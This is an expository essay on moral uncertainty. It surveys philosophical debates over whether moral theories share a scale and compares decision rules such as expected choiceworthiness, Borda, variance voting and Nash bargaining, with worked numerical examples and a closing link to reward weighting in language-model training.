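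When people disagree about what is good, even accurate anchors don't determine which scores a judge should be calibrated to. Suppose one annotator scores two answers 9 and 3, and another scores them 6 and 7. The averages are 7.5 and 5, so a judge calibrated to them will score the first answer higher. That may be right if the first annotator feels more strongly, but the first annotator may just use more of the scale.

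## Whether moral theories share a scale

Calibration gives an LLM judge's scores a unit by fitting them to human scores. Moral theories can't be calibrated this way, because there is no agreed list of actions with their true moral scores. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to weigh several against one another has to find a common unit some other way, and many philosophers doubt that one exists.

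### How one constant changes the verdict

The default rule that MacAskill and colleagues defend is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. If p_i is someone's credence in theory i, and CW_i(A) is the choiceworthiness of action A on that theory, the rule picks the action with the highest

$$EC(A) = \sum_i p_i\, CW_i(A)$$

Suppose Alice can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets. She has 80 per cent credence in common-sense morality, under which the meal is slightly better, and 20 per cent in the philosopher Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries have strong duties to the distant poor.

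| | Common sense (80%) | Singer's view (20%) | Expected choiceworthiness | The same, with Singer's numbers halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Bed nets | 0 | 12 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Alice should buy the nets if she uses the first set of numbers, but the meal if she halves the numbers for Singer's view. Halving them doesn't change how Singer's view ranks any actions or gambles. The nets win only if the gap between the two actions on Singer's view is more than four times the gap on common sense, because Alice's credence in common sense is four times as high. Since the rule depends only on these gaps, it needs the theories to share a unit, but their absolute levels don't have to be comparable.

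### No common unit, or no unit at all

Alice's two theories both have magnitudes and lack only an exchange rate. The same is true of hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and pain matter, and preference utilitarianism, on which it matters whether people get what they want. Cases where people want what they enjoy don't settle the exchange rate, because different cases can give different rates. Suppose a walk gives someone 1 unit of pleasure and a concert gives 3, and the person wants each with strength 2. A unit of pleasure is then worth 2 units of satisfied desire if we calculate the rate from the walk, but only two-thirds of a unit if we calculate it from the concert.

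If a Kantian theory that bans lying only sorts actions into permissible and forbidden, it contains no magnitudes to convert. Tarsney points out in *Vive la Différence?* that the expectation rule is undefined even for theories that rank all actions, because one can't multiply a position in a ranking by a probability. Assigning lying a finite penalty doesn't solve the problem, since a large enough gain in welfare would then justify a lie, which the Kantian denies. If the penalty is infinite, any nonzero credence in the ban would outweigh any finite amount of welfare.

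Some theories are also hard to express in numbers because they treat some good acts as optional. In *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), Hedden considers a morality on which giving to charity is admirable but optional. A person may give $1,000 online, give $1,000 by post, which is slower, or keep the money. Keeping it is as permissible as either gift, but anyone who gives should choose the faster method. If equally permissible options were equally choiceworthy, both gifts would score the same as keeping the money and therefore the same as each other, but this morality ranks the faster gift higher.

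In the strangest case, two theories differ only in how much everything matters. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who used to think her family and friends' welfare counted for more than strangers'. She now thinks everyone counts equally, and she could have reached this view in two ways. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Worth of a friend's welfare | Worth of a stranger's welfare |
|---|---|---|
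| Sophie's old view | 3 | 1 |
| Special relationships add nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone is like family | 3 | 3 |

The last two views rank all actions and gambles identically, so a sceptic may say they are the same theory. MacAskill and colleagues call the last view an amplified version of the other. If Sophie gives 20 per cent credence to one of them and 80 per cent to some non-utilitarian theory, the choice between them matters, because the amplified version has three times as much influence on her decision as the other would.

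### The sceptical argument

The philosophers James Hudson, Edward Gracely, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have all argued against comparing choiceworthiness across theories, and so has Hedden. Their arguments differ in detail, but the general case has four premises:

1. The expectation rule gives a verdict only if gaps in choiceworthiness are comparable across theories.
2. There is nothing more to choiceworthiness on a theory than how the theory ranks actions and gambles.
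3. Such a ranking leaves the unit open.
4. Nothing outside the theories supplies an exchange rate between their units.

It follows that expected choiceworthiness has no definite value, and nobody can decide by it.

The third premise holds because a ranking of gambles fixes only an interval scale. The other three are open to dispute.

Hedden supports the fourth premise with two theories that seem as similar as theories can be. On Totalism, the best world is the one with the most total happiness, and on Averagism, it is the one with the highest average happiness. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If we score worlds by total happiness for Totalism and by average happiness for Averagism, the rule favours the policy unless the agent's credence in Totalism is below about one in 12 billion.

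Multiplying Averagism's numbers makes this less extreme, but someone has to choose the multiplier. The next table shows how that choice affects the result for a person with equal credence in the two theories. The policy again halves average happiness, but the size of the new population varies.

| Worth of one unit of average happiness, in units of total happiness | New population at which the theories balance |
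|---|---|
| 1 | 12 billion and one |
| 6 billion | 18 billion |
| 12 billion | 24 billion |

Totalism prevails above the balance point and Averagism below it. Hedden objects that nothing in either theory determines where this point should be.

MacAskill and colleagues distinguish a comparison's arbitrariness from its lopsided result, and don't think a lopsided result counts against it. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the blast might ignite the atmosphere. That hypothesis would have dominated any calculation of expected value, but nobody would conclude that the end of the world must be less bad than it seems. Likewise, a moral theory should count for more if more is at stake on it. This is a fair reply to the complaint about swamping if the stakes really are higher, but it doesn't help us choose which row of the table to use.

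### Cases on which theories agree

One reply to the fourth premise is that theories often agree about something, and this agreement can fix the exchange rate between them. Jacob Ross suggested looking for two options whose difference in value is the same on both theories. In 2009, Andrew Sepielli made the idea more precise by proposing a search for three options, A, B and C, where both theories give the same ratio between the gap from A to B and the gap from B to C. Each gap is then treated as the same size on both theories.

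Hedden uses Averagism and Totalism to show what goes wrong with Sepielli's proposal. Let A, B and C be worlds with one inhabitant each, whose happiness is 10, 4 and 2 respectively. On both theories, the gap in value between A and B is three times the gap between B and C, so we give the worlds values of 10, 4 and 2 on both. Now let D, E and F be worlds with two inhabitants each, at the same three levels of happiness. Again, the first gap is three times the second on both theories. But on the scale we fixed with the one-person worlds, these worlds have values of 10, 4 and 2 on Averagism and 20, 8 and 4 on Totalism. If we had started with the two-person worlds, we would have equated the gaps that now differ by a factor of two. Agreement about ratios is easy to find, and different agreements imply different exchange rates between the theories. Sepielli has since abandoned the proposal.

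A variant sets the scale with a standard case, much as a metal cylinder once defined the kilogram. One could stipulate that the difference between listening to music and killing for fun is the same on every theory. MacAskill and colleagues object that moral theories disagree too much for this, since an egoist and a utilitarian would disagree sharply about how large that difference is. Even a trivial private choice won't work as the standard, because whether someone drinks a cup of tea matters equally on Totalism however many people exist, but matters less on Averagism as the population grows.

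Sepielli later suggested comparing how much blame an action deserves on each theory. Hedden replies that theories can differ about blame for reasons unrelated to how bad the action is. For example, on one theory nobody may deserve blame for anything, because people lack the required kind of free will, even though some actions are still far worse than others.

### Shared principles within a class of theories

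Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018), makes a more modest proposal, which looks for a shared reason instead of a matching ratio. Clara is sure that pleasure has value and that she should bring about as much value as possible. She is unsure whether beauty has value too. Call a unit of pleasure a hedon, and let an aestheton be the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon if beauty has value at all. If p is Clara's credence that only pleasure counts, the expected value of an option O is

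$$EV(O) = \text{hedons}(O) + (1-p)\,\text{aesthetons}(O)$$

With p at 0.6, an option with 4 hedons and 12 aesthetons is worth 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 8.8, less than the 10 for an option with 10 hedons and no beauty. The theory that values both goods already includes an exchange rate between them, and Clara has no doubts about pleasure that would make a hedon worth more on one theory than on the other.

A theory of this kind can also put two others on a common scale. If Clara wavered between valuing only pleasure and valuing only knowledge, a third theory that values both could connect them. MacAskill and colleagues give a similar example, in which one form of utilitarianism counts only humans and another counts all sentient creatures. Both treat human welfare in the same way, so it is natural to give a human life the same value in each.

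Tarsney calls a group of theories with enough shared content a comparability class, and argues that such classes exist outside utilitarianism. In one example, David believes in absolute duties and thinks a duty binds him whenever he is more than 50 per cent sure its conditions hold, so he must do something if he probably promised to do it. He can apply the same threshold when he doubts whether some type of act is forbidden at all. Using this threshold requires no expected values, but it doesn't help someone torn between David's duties and utilitarianism. Tarsney concedes that it is hard to imagine what could settle whether one may kill an innocent person to save seven others but not six.

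Even within a class, the method depends on the exchange rates being consistent. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with equal credence in three theories:

| Theory | Goods it values | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pleasure and knowledge | 1 unit of pleasure for 1 of knowledge |
| 2 | Knowledge and beauty | 1 unit of knowledge for 1 of beauty |
| 3 | Beauty and pleasure | 1 unit of beauty for 2 of pleasure |

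If each good keeps its value from one theory to the next, a unit of beauty is worth one unit of pleasure according to the first two theories, but two according to the third. Tarsney answers that a good keeps its value only other things being equal, and that a person with these credences needs some explanation of why pleasure is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues think this begs the question, because a sceptic denies that anyone needs to have beliefs about how the value of pleasure compares across theories.

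Tarsney recognises that the stipulation about Clara can fail in a less contrived way. She might think that if only pleasure matters, its value is an objective feature of the universe, but that if other things matter too, morality depends only on what people happen to care about. Pleasure then has value under both theories, but there is no obvious reason to think it has the same value under each.

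Still, Clara's original case is hard to dismiss, and it limits what the sceptic can conclude. The fourth premise says that *nothing* supplies an exchange rate. If shared content sometimes supplies one, then Clara has no reason to ignore her doubts about beauty just because Kantianism and utilitarianism can't be compared. Tarsney would distinguish uncertainties that allow comparison from those that don't, whether they are moral or factual.

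### A scale outside every theory

MacAskill and colleagues want more than this, and argue against the second premise. If Sophie can sensibly be unsure whether strangers matter as much as her family always did, or her family matters only as much as strangers always did, then a theory contains more than its ranking. The two views give different reasons why helping a stranger is good, and they make different feelings fitting. On the first view, Sophie may feel a new connection with people she has never met, while on the second it would be fitting for her to feel a sense of loss.

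MacAskill and colleagues explain the extra ingredient using a debate about physical quantities. Some philosophers hold that the basic facts about mass are relations, such as one object being heavier than another. On this view, a universe in which everything had twice the mass would be the same universe. Absolutists hold that each object has its own definite amount of mass, so the doubled universe would be different. MacAskill and colleagues are absolutists about choiceworthiness. They think each action has a definite amount of it, which can depend on which moral theory is true, and that these amounts all lie on a single scale.

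Tarsney raised two objections to MacAskill and colleagues' account. The first is that a person may give credence to theories that involve no such amounts. They accept this and say their account applies only given a particular view of what morality is. The second is that two people could share all their credences and all their comparisons between theories, yet still differ because everything mattered twice as much according to one of them. MacAskill and colleagues accept that possibility too. The difference would not affect any decision, but it is odd to have to believe in it.

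The larger difficulty is practical, because even if a universal scale made comparisons true or false, we would have no way to measure theories on it. Sophie's case seems clear because her old view weighted friends against strangers, and each new view keeps the weight she gave to one of the two groups. Without that history, we would have two utilitarian theories with the same rankings and no way to tell which was the amplified one. So the example supports comparison through shared content better than it supports a scale that also covers theories with nothing in common.

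Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. It is implausible that a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times as much on this theory as on utilitarianism, and much more plausible that the amounts are similar. Where intuition gives no single answer, MacAskill and colleagues recommend spreading one's credence over several versions of a theory that differ in scale. The expectation rule requires only a probability for each version.

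But the result can depend on which theory's unit we hold fixed. Suppose one prioritarian unit is equally likely to be worth a tenth of a utilitarian unit or ten of them. On average, it is worth 5.05 utilitarian units. By the same reasoning, a utilitarian unit is worth 5.05 prioritarian units on average. Someone with equal credence in the two theories would therefore favour the one whose unit they had not held fixed. On a universal scale, the right way is to assign the probabilities to the absolute amounts, but it is not clear how anyone would form an opinion about those.

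### Working back from decisions

Another way to get an exchange rate between theories is to start from judgements about what someone uncertain between them should do. Ross gives the example of choosing between veal and a vegetarian wrap. Saying that the choice matters a hundred times as much on Singer's theory as on traditional morality means, among other things, that someone unsure which theory is right should order the wrap if their credence in Singer's exceeds about 1 per cent.

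Stefan Riedener has turned this into a theorem, which Hedden summarises. Suppose that each theory's ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, and that our judgements about what people should do under moral uncertainty obey them too. Then we can choose a scale for every theory such that one action is better than another, given the uncertainty, exactly when its expected choiceworthiness is higher. The theorem closely resembles Harsanyi's, with theories in place of people, and has the same limitation. The exchange rates between theories are derived from the overall ranking of actions under uncertainty, so the theorem can't be used to construct that ranking from the theories alone.

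Hedden therefore finds the approach circular as a guide to action. It could still help make a person's judgements consistent. If Alice feels that 20 per cent credence in Singer's view is just enough to make the nets and the meal equally good, she is treating the gap between them as four times as large on Singer's view as on the other theory. Under the rule, she should then buy the nets if her credence rises to 25 per cent, and she can use the same ratio to compare other actions on the two theories. Hedden replies that he has few firm intuitions of this kind, except in extreme cases, and suspects that most people are the same.

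MacAskill and colleagues think Ross has the explanation backwards. We first judge that a lot is at stake if Singer is correct, and that is why it seems right for someone like Alice to give the money away. One could reply that comparisons between theories are just the outcome of careful thought about how to act under uncertainty, with no further fact behind them. This avoids the mysterious scale, but it means that comparisons can't be used to justify a decision that someone finds hard.

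### The harder problem of ordinal theories

Everything so far assumes that theories specify how much better one action is than another. Carr (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, calls the missing exchange rate between such theories the "easy" problem, because Carr considers several solutions promising, and reserves "hard" for theories that only rank actions. Even a perfect universal scale would not help with these, because they don't specify how far apart the actions are. Numbering the ranks and treating the numbers as choiceworthiness would add information that the theory doesn't contain.

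Carr first questions whether anyone should believe a purely ordinal theory. Such a theory can rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it can't represent the bombing as much worse than the smaller gift and the smaller gift as only slightly worse than the larger. A theory that leaves this out is hardly credible. Carr suspects that the theories people call ordinal usually contain some information about the size of such differences, though not enough to fix exact numbers.

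The proposal represents such theories with imprecise choiceworthiness, a set of numerical functions instead of one. Each theory includes only what all its functions share. In Alice's case, suppose that on Singer's view the nets beat the meal by between 10 and 30 points in common sense's unit, and that there is no fact about where in this range the gap lies. The nets then have an expected choiceworthiness between 2 and 6, against 1.6 for the meal, so every function ranks them higher. If the range started at 5 points, the nets' lowest value would be 1, and some functions would rank the meal higher. This resembles Sen's method, which ranks options only when every admissible exchange rate gives the same ranking.

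The approach can represent a theory with precise magnitudes by a set that fixes every ratio of gaps, and a purely ordinal theory by a set that includes every order-preserving stretch. But Carr admits that with purely ordinal theories the rules become extraordinarily permissive, and exclude little besides options that some alternative matches or beats on every theory and beats on at least one. Someone who finds this too permissive can take it as a sign that the theories weren't purely ordinal after all. That may be true of most theories with a serious following, but it is less convincing for the Kantian ban, whose defenders often insist that the wrongness of a lie does not come in amounts.

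### Doing without theories

Carr's preferred answer to the easy problem, published in 2020, rejects the first premise. A person doesn't need to compare theories, because they can be uncertain directly about how choiceworthy an action is. Let u be the true moral choiceworthiness function, whatever it may be. The expected choiceworthiness of an action a is then

$$E[u(a)] = \sum_{\lambda} \Pr\big(u(a) = \lambda\big)\,\lambda$$

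where λ runs over the values that a might have. Alice might think it 80 per cent likely that the nets are 2 points worse than the meal and 20 per cent likely that they are 12 points better. On average they are then 0.2 × 12 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.8 points better, as in the first table, and no theory appears in the calculation.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that the shared unit has only moved into the probabilities. Suppose a man unsure about eating fish learns that Singer endorses one numerical function and the moral philosopher W. D. Ross another. Even if he ignores the underlying theories and divides his credence between the two functions, he has no reason to think that a point on one equals a point on the other, so averaging them would be unjustified.

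Aboodi also describes a woman whose doubts come from her own conflicting intuitions. She first supposes that animal suffering hardly matters, and scores eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. She then supposes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Her frustration at missing a good meal is equally bad on either assumption, so avoiding the fish still scores −1, while eating it scores −6 on the same scale. If she gives both assumptions equal credence, eating the fish averages −2.5 and avoiding it −1, so she should avoid it. Her numbers share a unit because she kept one in mind when she assigned them, and they would still share it if she called each set of numbers a theory.

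## Deciding under moral uncertainty without a shared scale

The woman in Aboodi's example could average her scores because she had kept one unit in mind. Someone torn between theories with little in common has no such unit but still has to act. Philosophers have proposed several rules for this situation, none of which needs an exchange rate between theories as an input.

Suppose a foundation can fund one of four projects, and its director has some credence in each of three moral theories. One counts only human welfare, one assigns value to wild species and their habitats, and one forbids deliberate harm to animals. This case adapts an example from *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019).

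| Project | Human welfare (40%) | Conservation (35%) | Animal rights (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria drug, tested on animals | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Forest protection | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Rabies vaccine for dogs, which also protects people and endangered wolves | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Migraine research on monkeys caught in the wild | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Each column is a separate interval scale. All three run from 0 to 10, but nobody knows what a point in one column is worth in another. The monkey research is worse than the rabies vaccine under every theory, so it should never rank first.

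### My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option

Under My Favourite Theory, the director chooses whatever the theory with the highest credence ranks first. That theory is human welfare, so the director chooses the malaria drug. Under My Favourite Option, the director chooses the action most likely to be right. This is the forest, because it is the best project on two theories with a combined credence of 60 per cent.

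My Favourite Theory's recommendation depends on how one counts theories. If the director distinguished two versions of the human welfare theory, with the same ranking and 20 per cent credence each, conservation would become the favourite and the forest would win. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten versions, and 10 per cent in egoism. Under the rule, this person should follow egoism, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9 per cent. One can reply that two theories count as one if they will certainly never disagree about what to do, but the ten versions of utilitarianism may well disagree in some cases.

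Both rules ignore second places. The rabies vaccine comes second on every theory, which looks like a strong point in its favour.

### The Borda rule

MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule for theories that only rank actions. On each theory, an action scores the number of actions it beats minus the number that beat it. The rule weights these scores by credence:

$$B(a) = \sum_i p_i\,\big(\text{worse}_i(a) - \text{better}_i(a)\big)$$

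The rabies vaccine wins with a score of 2 − 1 = 1, because it beats two projects and loses to one on every theory. The malaria drug scores 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, the forest also scores 0.6, and the monkey research scores −2.2.

The forest beats every other project by 60 to 40, so it would win under any rule that always picks an action if it beats each rival one to one. MacAskill and colleagues reject such rules because more credence in a theory can lead to a result that is worse by that theory's own ranking. In their example, a military commander with credence in five theories uses a rule that picks the option whose heaviest one-to-one defeat is smallest. When her credence in one theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4, the rule switches from D to B, although that theory ranks D above B. Rules that award points for each position in a ranking can't have this problem. Of these, only Borda also gives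 a tie whenever the two actions in every pair are equally likely to be the better one.

Christian Tarsney objects that Borda introduces magnitudes into theories that have none, because it treats every step down a ranking as equal. On human welfare, moving from the malaria drug to the rabies vaccine lowers the Borda score by 2 points, as does moving from the vaccine to the monkey research, although the theory's own scores are 10, 4 and 3. If a theory only ranked the projects, it would have no gaps to misrepresent, but the rule would still treat the steps as equal. MacAskill and colleagues reply that Borda scores are a way of reaching a decision and do not describe choiceworthiness. That answers the charge that the scores misdescribe the theories, but the equal steps still decide the outcome. Awarding 5, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four positions instead would give the forest 3 points, the malaria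 drug 2.6 and the vaccine 2.

Tarsney's alternative is the uncovered set. Roughly, it excludes an action if some rival beats both that action and everything that action beats. In this example, the forest is the only option left.

MacAskill and colleagues also need to combine theories that only rank actions with theories that measure how much better one action is than another. They suggest giving the ranking theories' Borda scores the same variance as the other theories' scores, then adding them all. Tarsney argues that theories differ in structure in many other ways, so a scheme for two kinds of theory would still be incomplete.

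### Equal range and equal variance

When theories do have magnitudes, Borda ignores them. In 2000 the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available action as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. This rule rescales each theory's scores to the same range and then averages them, weighting each theory by its credence.

Variance voting gives the scores equal variance instead. If m_i and s_i are the mean and standard deviation of theory i's scores for the available actions, it picks the action with the highest

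$$V(a) = \sum_i p_i\,\frac{CW_i(a) - m_i}{s_i}$$

The table shows the totals under both rules. The last column leaves out the monkey research.

| Project | Equal range | Equal variance | Equal variance, three projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria drug | 6.7 | 0.46 | −0.30 |
| Forest protection | 6.0 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Rabies vaccine | 7.0 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Monkey research | 1.2 | −1.00 | – |

With all four projects, the rabies vaccine wins under equal range and the malaria drug wins under equal variance. The difference comes mainly from animal rights, whose scores cluster at the two ends of the scale and so have a standard deviation of 4.5, against 3.6 for human welfare. Equal range doesn't adjust for this, but equal variance shrinks the animal rights scores more, so that theory counts less in the vaccine's favour.

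MacAskill and colleagues think equal range gives such two-class theories far too much influence. They imagine that Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible action is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony, and 1 per cent in an absolute ban on lying. If the two theories get equal ranges over all possible actions, lying is as bad under the ban as forcing those 10 billion people to live in agony is under utilitarianism. Sophie then may not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. The result would be the same if her credence in the ban were one in 100 million.

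### The case for equal say

Lockhart defended equal range as fair competition between theories, but one could defend other rules the same way, such as equalising the gap between the best action and the average one. MacAskill and colleagues therefore propose two precise meanings of "equal say".

One is geometric. A theory that scores all actions equally has no influence on the decision, so we can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. Treat the scores of n actions as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The nearest point with equal coordinates gives every action the mean score m, and its distance from the theory's own point is

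$$\sqrt{\sum_a \big(CW(a) - m\big)^2} = \sqrt{n}\; s$$

Theories therefore lie at equal distances exactly when their standard deviations are equal.

The other meaning comes from voting power. Suppose we have no idea how credence will be divided among theories, and we then increase our credence in one of them very slightly. The theory has more say the more this change raises the expected choiceworthiness of our decision, measured by that theory's own scores. MacAskill and colleagues report a proof that only equal variance makes this gain the same for every theory, if we use the same scaling to decide and to measure the gain. Roughly, doubling the spread of a theory's scores doubles both its effect on decisions and the value of each effect on the theory's scale. The gain therefore grows with the square of the spread, which is the variance.

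These arguments favour equal variance over equal range as a way to give theories equal say, but they don't show that theories ought to have equal say. Andrew Sepielli objects that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. MacAskill and colleagues agree that fairness would be a bad reason to believe that two theories' units are equal. But they claim that when no fact relates the units, any scaling other than equal variance favours one theory for no reason. For example, equating the units of Totalism and Averagism in a one-person world would make Totalism decisive in almost every real decision about population, while equating them in a world with a vast population would favour Averagism.

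This is a reasonable default for someone who has no basis for comparison. It would be a mistake for theories that share content, such as two forms of utilitarianism that agree about human welfare but not about animals. For those, MacAskill and colleagues keep the common scale and make the variance of the whole group equal to that of other theories.

### Which actions set the scale

In the last column of the table, the malaria drug falls from first place to last because the monkey research, which nobody would fund, is no longer an option. Without it, conservation's scores are 7, 10 and 9, and their standard deviation falls from 3.9 to 1.2, so each point on conservation counts about three times as much. The top choice under the Borda rule also changes, from the vaccine to the forest. As one would expect from Arrow's and Sen's theorems, how rules of this sort rank two options can depend on which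 other options are included.

One could calculate the variance over all conceivable actions, which MacAskill and colleagues call the broad version. They lean towards the narrow version, which uses only the available actions, because nobody knows how a project ranks among everything conceivable. They add that the usual worry about manipulation doesn't apply, because theories can't misrepresent their rankings. But they admit that someone troubled by cases like this could reasonably prefer the broad version.

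Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest equalising the variance only over actions that no alternative beats on every theory. This would stop the monkey research from affecting the result, though any serious fifth proposal could still change the order of the other projects.

Listing the same option twice causes a similar problem. If the director listed the same malaria drug from two suppliers as separate projects, the vaccine would win under equal variance. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a runaway train threatens five people, and the Borda rule favours flicking a switch to divert it. But if the switch can move left or right to the same effect, the rule favours doing nothing.

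Their remedy is a measure, which gives every action a size, with all the sizes adding up to 1. Splitting an action splits its size, so two versions of the malaria drug would together count as much as one did. The measure also lets the broad version handle some theories with no best or worst possible action, for which equal range is undefined. It is hard to say where the sizes should come from. One suggestion is to use a person's original credences, before any evidence, but Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, sees no reason why past credences should determine what is right to do now. He adds that a real duplicate, as opposed to one action described in two ways, adds size and can still change the verdict. Tarsney doubts that any natural measure would keep irrelevant facts about the situation from affecting Borda's result.

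### Magnifying a theory that barely cares

Scaling theories to equal variance also magnifies small differences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense morality and faces two unrelated choices. The table uses their numbers.

| Choice | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one person or let two die | Killing is better by 1 | Letting die is better by 19 |
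| Give $1 million to prevent human extinction or to help homeless people | Preventing extinction is better by 19 | Helping homeless people is better by 1 |

If Jenny standardises the scores for each choice separately, a gap of 1 and a gap of 19 both become two standard deviations, so both choices end in ties. If she treats the choices as one decision with four combinations, letting two die and preventing extinction wins easily, because it scores 9 on both theories, on scales that run from −10 to 10.

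MacAskill and colleagues respond to worries about stakes by saying that when theories are incomparable, there is no fact about which has more at stake. Jenny's case doesn't rely on this comparison, because total utilitarianism itself makes the choice about money 19 times as important as the choice about killing. The narrow rule discards this information whenever she makes the choices one at a time.

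### Bargaining and parliaments

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore a different idea, which treats theories as parties to a negotiation. They adapt a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. The rule picks the action, or lottery over actions, with the largest value of

$$\prod_i \big(u_i(a) - d_i\big)^{p_i}$$

where u_i(a) is the score of a on theory i and d_i is that theory's score if the parties fail to agree. Doubling a theory's scores multiplies the product by the same factor for every action, and adding a constant changes u_i and d_i equally. The rule therefore needs neither shared units nor shared levels.

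Nash bargaining needs a disagreement score for each theory, but theories don't really negotiate, so nothing observable fixes these scores. One option is to use each theory's lowest score after excluding any project that another project beats on every theory. Here, that gives disagreement scores of 0, 7 and 1. The malaria drug and the forest each leave at least one theory with no gain over its disagreement score, so the product of the gains is zero. The rabies vaccine brings gains of 4, 2 and 8, and no lottery gives a higher product. If the monkey research is included when finding the lowest scores, the disagreement scores become 0, 0 and 0, and the best choice is a lottery with about a one-third chance of the malaria drug and a two-thirds chance of the vaccine.

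The Nash rule tends to favour compromises. Suppose a donor is unsure whether poverty or animal suffering matters more, and each further pound does as much good as the last. Maximising expected choiceworthiness then gives everything to one cause, unless the two are exactly tied. The Nash rule, with the worst available outcome as the disagreement point, divides the money in proportion to credence. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant report that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. But the Nash rule rates a weighted coin toss that sends all the money to one cause as highly as the split, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would accept the toss. The rule also gives Jenny a coin toss for each of her choices when she takes them separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximising expected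 choiceworthiness is better.

Newberry and Ord imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and vote believing that an option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even small groups have something to trade. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. In the foundation's case, the delegates would expect a vote without a deal to give a 40 per cent chance of the malaria drug and a 60 per cent chance of the forest. That is worth 4 on human welfare, 8.8 on conservation and 6.4 on animal rights. The rabies vaccine scores 4, 9 and 9, so the delegates have good reason to settle on it. In general, though, the proposal doesn't specify what the delegates will agree on.

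### Gustafsson's sequential argument

Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory in 2014. Gustafsson now rejects it because of an argument that also applies to Borda, equal range and equal variance. Suppose you have equal credence in two theories and are about to read a paper with a strong new argument for one of them. Your credence in whichever theory it supports will rise to 60 per cent. You will then choose between a bold action and a safe one, and what the bold action does depends on which theory the paper supports.

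| | Bold action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|
| The paper supports theory 1 | 5 on theory 1, 1 on theory 2 | 4 on both |
| The paper supports theory 2 | 1 on theory 1, 5 on theory 2 | 4 on both |

The argument runs as follows:

1. If the paper supports theory 1, the bold action is better on theory 1 and the safe action is better on theory 2. Without a comparison of the gaps, the only difference between the theories is credence, so all these rules follow theory 1 and pick the bold action.
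2. If the paper supports theory 2, they pick the bold action for the same reason. Anyone who follows these rules will therefore always be bold.
3. If theory 1 is true, the chance that the paper supports it is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 60 per cent. Always being bold is then worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on theory 1. By symmetry, it is also worth 3.4 on theory 2.
4. Always being safe is worth 4 on theory 1 and 4 on theory 2.

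You know in advance that another plan is better whichever theory is true. This conclusion doesn't require comparing the two theories' units, because each expected value is calculated within a single theory. The Nash rule does only slightly better. With the worst available scores as its disagreement point, it selects the bold action with 60 per cent probability each time, which gives an expected value of 3.64 under both theories.

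Equal range and equal variance go wrong here because they change the exchange rate between the theories. They set the value of a point on theory 2 at one third of a point on theory 1 in the first situation and at three points in the second. You would prefer the bold action after news for theory 1 only if you thought a point on theory 2 was worth less than half a point on theory 1, and after news for theory 2 only if you thought it was worth more than two, so no constant rate supports both preferences.

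Because it may seem odd that the news changes the available outcomes, Gustafsson gives a longer version in which a random event, unrelated to the news, determines the stakes. In this version, following the rules is worth 5.3 on each theory, and always choosing the safe option is worth 6.

Gustafsson considers several replies. You could make a plan at the start and stick to it, but you would have to ignore the new moral argument, and it is unclear why your earlier credences should govern your later choice. You could equalise the theories' ranges over all the plans available at the start, which avoids the bad plan but makes your choice depend on options you can no longer take. You could also object to step 3 and say that the chance of each kind of news should stay at 50 per cent when we suppose that theory 1 is true. Gustafsson answers that calculating this way would sometimes imply that you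 should not maximise expected choiceworthiness, even when the theories are fully comparable.

Newberry and Ord concede that a parliament that makes decisions separately can choose a series of actions worse than another available series. Considering all of life's decisions at once would remove the problem, but nobody could do that.

Gustafsson suggests maximising expected choiceworthiness with a fixed exchange rate between theories, even an arbitrary one. Any constant rate rules out plans that are worse on every theory. This gives the broad version of variance voting an advantage over the narrow one, as long as the broad version's measure stays the same from one decision to the next.

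### The same formula in reward training

In 2021 Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman applied variance voting to reinforcement learning, training agents on simple simulated moral dilemmas. The same formula has since appeared in language model training, for a different purpose. GDPO's weighted sum of standardised rewards, described earlier, is the formula for V(a) with rewards in place of theories, weights in place of credences, and sampled responses in place of actions. Variance voting picks the action with the highest total, whereas GDPO rescales the totals and uses them as advantages to adjust the probabilities of responses.

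The objection about which actions set the scale also applies here. Suppose the foundation's table showed three rewards for four sampled responses. The first response would have an advantage of 0.46, so training would make it more likely. Without the poor response in the last row, the first response's advantage would be −0.30, and training would make it less likely.

Duplicates are less of a problem for language models, because sampling weights each answer by its probability, and moral philosophers have no such measure over options. If a model gives an answer in ten paraphrases, the paraphrases share the answer's probability, so on average they count no more than a single version would. But these probabilities change during training, and the exchange rate between rewards changes with them.

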